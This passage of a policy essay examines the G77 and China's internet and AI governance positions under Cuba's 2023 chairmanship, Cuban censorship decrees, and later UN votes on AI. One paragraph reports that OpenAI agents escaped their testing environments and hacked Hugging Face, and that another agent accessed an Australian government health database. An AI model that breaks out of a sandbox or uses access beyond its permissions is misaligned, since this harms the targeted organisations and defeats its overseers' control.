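The Cuban government has also restricted its own citizens' internet access. On 11 July 2021 thousands of Cubans joined the largest anti-government protests in decades, which spread quickly through videos on social media. Internet traffic from the island briefly collapsed that afternoon. Over the following days NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, found that ETECSA's network was restricting WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and some Telegram servers.

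When asked about this two days after the protests began, Foreign Minister Rodríguez Parrilla said the situation was complex and that power cuts could affect telecommunications. He added that Cuba would never give up its right to defend itself, and accused the United States of stirring up the unrest through an online campaign. Power cuts would not affect messaging apps alone, so the appeal to self-defence is the more informative part of his reply.

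The government had also given itself legal tools. Decree-Law 370, in force since 2019, allows officials to fine people for posting material contrary to "the social interest" or good morals. In August 2021, a month after the protests, the government issued Decree-Law 35 on telecommunications and an accompanying list of "cybersecurity incidents" that includes spreading false news and harming the country's reputation. President Díaz-Canel defended the decree as a measure against disinformation and online lies. Many governments share these concerns, but Cuba's rules are broad enough for officials to treat ordinary criticism as an offence.

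The government also restricts ways around ETECSA's monopoly. In November 2026 the foreign ministry reminded embassies in Havana that they may not use or import equipment for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, according to 14ymedio's *El régimen cubano prohíbe el uso de Starlink a las embajadas extranjeras* (2026). Two months earlier, ETECSA had explained why most of its base stations had stopped working.

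Cuba's record shows how one-sided paragraph 27 is, though it does not disprove the complaint about sanctions. The Group asked the Compact to recognise that foreign governments can cut people off from the internet, but left out that people's own governments can do it more quickly.

### Human rights

The Group never used the phrase "human rights" in the submission's 73 paragraphs. It asked that the Compact reaffirm the right to development, which the UN recognised in 1986 as belonging to peoples as well as individuals, and the sovereign right of states to make their own internet rules. The only freedom it named was "the freedom of trade and investment". The Group's list of statements includes none for the thematic session on human rights online.

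The section is more likely missing because the members could not agree on what to say than because the Group had no statement on the subject in May. Chile, Ghana and Kenya belong to both the Group and the Freedom Online Coalition, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing on a paragraph about online speech with China, Cuba and Saudi Arabia. The missing statement could have led to the missing section, since the Group reused much of its statement on digital trust in the submission almost word for word. But the Group had no listed statements on digital commons or the Sustainable Development Goals either, and it still wrote about open-source software and the Goals at some length.

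The Group's leaders referred to human rights twice in Havana, so the omission was not a settled policy. They said that sanctions damage these rights and that science can help everyone to enjoy them. They did not treat human rights as a limit on what a government may do to its own citizens online, which is how digital rights groups mainly use the idea.

Global Partners Digital's *Food for thought* (2023) criticised Guterres's policy brief for requesting AI "aligned with human values" instead of citing human rights law, and for discussing harmful content without enough safeguards. Human rights law gives people something more definite than "values" to invoke against a government. The objection applies more strongly to the Group, which asked in paragraph 61 for action by "all relevant stakeholders" against disinformation and included no protection for speech. The Cuban government could have cited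 that paragraph in support of Decree-Law 35.

### How much of this was Cuba's doing?

Much of this wording predates Cuba's chairmanship. The G77 (2022) describes its ministers' annual declarations as the "primary source" of its agreed positions, and a chair looking for language that 134 governments will accept naturally starts there. The G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2022), adopted when Pakistan held the chair, contains most of the digital priorities listed at the start of the 2023 submission. In Havana, the leaders also repeated its sentence on "win-win" cooperation and "a community of shared future for humankind", adding a reference to science and technology to suit the summit.

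Some of the language that Cuba and the Group used about digital technology matches earlier Chinese phrasing. Xi Jinping has promoted the "community of shared future" since 2013, and the Cuban delegation's April statement on internet governance used the formula that goes with it, "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", which is also a slogan of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The right of each country to choose its own model of network governance also appeared in Xi's speech at the 2015 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries of the "containment" and "suppression" of China, and the Group used the same two words about technology later that year. The resemblance suggests that China influenced the Group's language on digital technology at least as much as Cuba did, though it does not prove that Chinese diplomats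 drafted these passages.

The language also outlasted Cuba's year as chair. In the G77's *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024), agreed in Kampala in January, the leaders repeated the Havana paragraph on monopoly and containment word for word. This is weaker evidence of lasting support than it seems, because members presumably negotiated much of the Kampala text while Cuba was still chair. The passage on sanctions is nearly the same as in the 2023 submission, but changes halfway through from "we reaffirm" to "reiterated". The Group's ministers write their declarations in the past tense, so somebody had probably copied the passage from one of those.

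The leaders defended Cuba more openly in Kampala than they had in Havana. They expressed solidarity with Cuba by name and called on the US government to end the "blockade", which the Havana Declaration does not mention. As host and chair in Havana, Cuba had apparently accepted a more general text.

### What governments kept in 2024 and 2025

The Compact left the argument over internet governance roughly where the Tunis Agenda had left it. In September 2024 governments agreed that internet governance should remain global and multistakeholder, with each party in its own role, and should follow the Geneva and Tunis texts, including on enhanced cooperation. This wording included both the texts the Group preferred and the word "multistakeholder", which its critics preferred. Governments also committed to respect human rights online and refrain from internet shutdowns, neither of which the Group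 had requested in its 2023 submission.

The Group had hoped to reopen the question of enhanced cooperation at the 20-year review of WSIS in 2025. By then, according to CADE's *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*, the Group was asking for more financing, a return to the original WSIS mandate and a fairer system of digital governance. It also repeated its complaint that sanctions restrict access to technology and digital platforms.

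The Group had moved a little on human rights. UN DESA, the UN's department of economic and social affairs, posted a version of the review's draft outcome with the Group's edits. The first paragraph of that version mentions the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The next sentence contains a promise of "full respect for human rights" but seems to let that respect vary with circumstances.

The General Assembly adopted the outcome of the review on 17 December 2025. The outcome reaffirmed the Geneva and Tunis texts again and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The Group had spoken well of the Forum in 2023, but it had also been seeking equal decision-making power for governments, under the name of enhanced cooperation. The Forum does not provide this because it can only discuss policy.

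## Artificial intelligence in the Group's 2023 texts

In early 2023 the Group already wanted governments to have an equal say over the internet, but it took most of the year to ask for the same on artificial intelligence. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only two months before the consultations on the Compact opened, and Pedroso did not mention AI at the first meeting. When the Group addressed AI in May, it treated it mainly as another technology that poor countries might miss out on.

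### From May to December

Adiel Guevara Rodríguez, a third secretary at the Cuban mission, read out the Group's position at the thematic session on 25 May. According to the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023), he cited an UNCTAD estimate that AI might contribute $13 trillion to $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030. He said that developing countries would need faster and better internet connections as AI advanced, and that other countries should share what they had learned about using it. Most of the speech was about the digital divide and training.

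Guevara addressed rules in one sentence, saying that governments "can explore the possibility" of using the Compact to develop norms, principles and regulatory standards for AI in sustainable development, with the "effective participation of developing countries". This is very cautious, even for a diplomatic text. The Group said only that the Compact could look into whether norms were possible, and did not ask for them. The norms would also have covered only the use of AI to speed up development, so they would probably not have included a rule about testing a dangerous system before its release.

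The Group also wanted the use of AI in information and communication technologies to take into account, "as appropriate", the declaration of principles that governments adopted at the WSIS in Geneva in 2003. This was the closest the Group came in May to an ethical standard for AI, because the declaration reaffirmed human rights, including freedom of expression. But the declaration dealt with the internet of 2003, and "as appropriate" lets each government decide which principles apply.

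Paragraphs 65 and 66 of the written submission repeat both sentences almost word for word. The G77 also listed open AI models among the digital public goods that the Compact should promote (paragraph 40). The developer of an open model publishes the numbers it learned in training, so others can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. A health ministry could use one without sending patients' records abroad or depending on a foreign company to keep the service running, though it would still need powerful computers and people who can run them. The Group added that digital public goods should "adhere to international and domestic laws". A government with broad censorship laws could use that condition to exclude a model that answers political questions more freely than those laws allow.

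The Group of 77's Havana declaration mentions AI once, in paragraph 31. The sentence is mainly about affordable connections for remote and rural communities, but it ends by also calling for conditions that ensure "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence". The declaration does not specify who should create these conditions and does not address who should write the rules for AI.

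The reference to AI in the leaders' declaration is in paragraph 31 of the official English text. *Havana declaration*, an analysis by Digital Watch, the monitoring service of the training organisation Diplo, mistakenly notes an "absence of single references to artificial intelligence" and raises the possibility that the Group feared AI would distract from the digital divide. It also describes the Group's support for "open-source models" as a possible influence on its approach to AI. However, the leaders endorsed only "open-science models" in the declaration (paragraph 21), meaning ways of giving the public access to research. The Group's support for open AI models is in the written submission.

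The Group made its strongest request on 11 December, at a consultation on the science and technology chapter of the Pact for the Future. On its behalf, the Cuban delegation called for "the full and equal participation of all countries" in drawing up and deciding on recommendations for international AI governance. It added that any AI governance framework must consider the particular needs of developing countries. It also mentioned "risks" from using new technologies, including AI, but did not name any. In May, the only danger it had described was a wider digital divide.

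The wording about "recommendations" probably refers to the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which Guterres set up in October to recommend how to govern AI internationally. The Group had already asked for "full and equal participation" in the Compact talks, so in December it was extending an existing demand to AI.

In the December statement, the delegation also settled a question about the August silence procedure by confirming that the Group had sent a letter on 17 August. The delegation again called the "excessive and negative caveating" of technology transfer unacceptable.

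### Access, capacity and a say in the rules

In these texts, the Group asked for access to AI, the capacity to build and regulate it, and a say in international rules, but it rarely distinguished between these three requests.

| Text | Access | Capacity | A say in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May statement | Access to emerging technologies "on an equal footing" | Training for "productive use" | "Effective participation of developing countries" in possible norms |
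| Written submission | Open AI models; preferential access to advanced technologies | Training for "productive use" | Same as in May |
| Havana Declaration | "More equitable" access and use | "More equitable" development | Nothing specific to AI |
| 11 December statement | Technology transfer on favourable terms | Training for "productive use" | "Full and equal participation of all countries" |

A country can have any one of three things without the others: access to AI, the capacity to adapt and test it, and a say in international standards for testing it. For example, a hospital in Lusaka that pays for a foreign chatbot has access to AI. Zambia has capacity if its engineers can adapt a model to local languages and its regulator can test the system before the hospital relies on it. It has a say if its diplomats help decide what such tests should involve in every country.

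In December the Group argued that technology transfer and training were vital for getting rules that suit developing countries. This is partly right, because a delegation without experts can do little in negotiations. But having the technology doesn't in itself give a country influence over the rules. Millions of people in a country can use AI while its government has no part in making them, and every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly regardless of its computing resources.

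Treating the three as one demand also had a practical drawback, because a government that does not want to share decisions can offer training courses and say that it has partly met the demand. The Group made this easier by asking for training in "productive use", which suggests teaching people to operate AI systems more than to inspect them.

### Were developing countries shut out?

The best evidence for the Group's complaint came after Cuba's year as chair. In September 2024 Guterres's advisory body published a count of the countries involved in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of them (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Only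 the seven members of the G7 had taken part in all of them, which is unsurprising because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement.

This supports the claim that most developing countries were absent when others began to write rules for AI. It is weaker evidence that their absence did them much harm. Most of the seven initiatives produced non-binding principles or declarations. The count also left out UN agreements such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which developing countries helped to adopt. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, all large members of the Group, joined the Bletchley declaration, so the exclusion was heaviest among the Group's smaller and poorer members.

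Some of the rules that matter most to the Group's members are national or regional laws. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers systems used in the EU wherever they were built. A Kenyan company that sells an AI system there has to follow the Act, and an equal seat at the UN would not give Kenya a say in it.

"Full and equal participation" in every decision is also hard to defend if taken strictly. Rules for the most powerful AI systems will achieve little unless the few countries whose companies build those systems accept them, and 193 governments negotiating by consensus may produce very vague rules. In September 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made a more modest version of the demand, saying that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). An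 opportunity to shape the rules is easier to justify than equal control over them, since AI affects countries that do not build it.

### What the Group left out

In its 2023 positions on AI, the Group did not mention military uses of AI, specific duties for the companies that develop it, or the possibility of people losing control of it.

The omission of military use probably means little, because the UN deals with weapons mainly in other forums, above all the General Assembly's First Committee, which covers disarmament. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a text from that committee on the risks of integrating AI into the command of nuclear weapons, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports. Cuba had long supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but on its own behalf rather than the Group's.

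Loss of control over AI was a newer subject for diplomats in May 2023, but not an obscure one. Five days after the thematic session, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When the Group referred to unspecified "risks" in December, several of its members had already signed the Bletchley declaration, which mentions problems of control.

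The lack of duties for developers is harder to explain, because Michel Roberto de Souza, another speaker from the global South, raised them at the same session. He spoke for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation. In *Global Digital Compact Deep Dive*, de Souza (2023) asked for human rights impact assessments before anyone develops, buys or deploys an AI system. He also wanted the Compact to reinforce technology companies' responsibility for human rights and to build on a UN call for a moratorium or even a ban on tools that cannot comply with human rights law.

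The Group came closest to proposing requirements for AI developers in paragraph 14 of its submission, which said that companies and social media platforms should follow the rules of the countries where they operate and be accountable for their behaviour. The Group did not apply this to AI or propose anything that a developer should do before releasing a system.

The Group had a reasonable case for putting development first. Most of its members had no company close to building the most advanced models, and their diplomats had little time. Missing out on better health care or farming was a more immediate problem for them than a future system that nobody could control. Safety rules can also protect the companies and countries that are already ahead. Two members, speaking for themselves and not for the Group, made these points at the UN in September 2026. Jahangir and Hendrix quote Nigeria's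 vice president, Kashim Shettima: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow the most advanced AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

The main objection is that an AI system can harm a country that does not own it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government database of health statistics. A poor country with few security specialists would probably find such an intrusion harder to detect and repair. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting focused on safety risks from increasingly capable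 AI, including loss of human control.

Access can also bring harm, because governments that have the technology can use it in ways that put people at risk. De Souza said that Latin American governments were increasingly using AI in public services without proper debate or safeguards, and that facial recognition in public spaces was spreading.

The Group's priorities made sense in May 2023, but it could have addressed safety as well. It could have asked both for training and for developers to test their systems, with no obvious conflict between the two. Leaving out safety also weakened the Group's demand to help write the rules, because it didn't tell other governments what it wanted in them.

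### AI at the UN after 2023

The Group became more direct when Uganda took the chair. On 29 February 2024 Marvin Ikondere, a Ugandan third secretary, repeated the call for equal participation and said the UN should have a "vital leading role" in AI governance. He asked why the outline of the Compact contained only a "placeholder" on emerging technologies, including AI, and said that talks on a separate General Assembly resolution should not settle the matter first.

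The Assembly adopted that resolution on 21 March. The United States led it, and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, as the Morning Star reported. China then put forward its own resolution on helping countries build capacity in AI, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July. The Group had raised this subject repeatedly, but China had its own interest in it, and a shared theme is not enough to show that the Group's texts influenced the resolution.

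The wording of the Compact is better evidence that the Group had some influence. The first full draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, already called the "equitable participation of all states and people" its cornerstone. In the AI section of the final text, adopted in September 2024, governments recognised the need for "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries". This is close to what the Group had said in December, although "full and equal" is a common phrase at the UN and other delegations may have proposed it too. Governments also promised to help developing countries access, develop, use and govern AI, which covers much more than the "productive use" the Group had mentioned.

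The Compact also provided for a new scientific panel to assess AI and a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others could discuss it. On 26 August 2025, the Assembly set out how both would work, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United Nations General Assembly resolution on Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* gave the aim as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides, which were also the Group's priorities.

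The Assembly later approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reports that Paraguay joined the United States in voting against and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the Group. The first Global Dialogue took place in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue lets developing countries discuss AI on equal terms, but it can't make binding rules.

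The Group split much more visibly in November 2026 in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. The committee approved a draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

Russia, which does not belong to the Group, introduced the draft. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. All but Belarus belong to the Group. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI for development. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Aleshin, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, used familiar arguments, saying that the drafters opposed a monopoly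 on AI by selected states or companies and wanted wider access for developing countries.

These arguments did not unite the Group. Since 183 countries took part in the vote, at most ten UN members were missing, and more than 120 of the Group's members must have taken part. Only 79 countries voted in favour, so more than 40 of the Group's members abstained or voted against.

Much of the opposition was about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected mainly to procedure. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, and Paraguay voted against it. Cuba told the committee that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting its rules, which stated the three demands more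 clearly than the Group had in 2023. This position is consistent with a vote in favour, but EconoTimes does not report how Cuba voted.

Zambia, which had helped lead the negotiations on the Compact, abstained. It pointed out that nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026.
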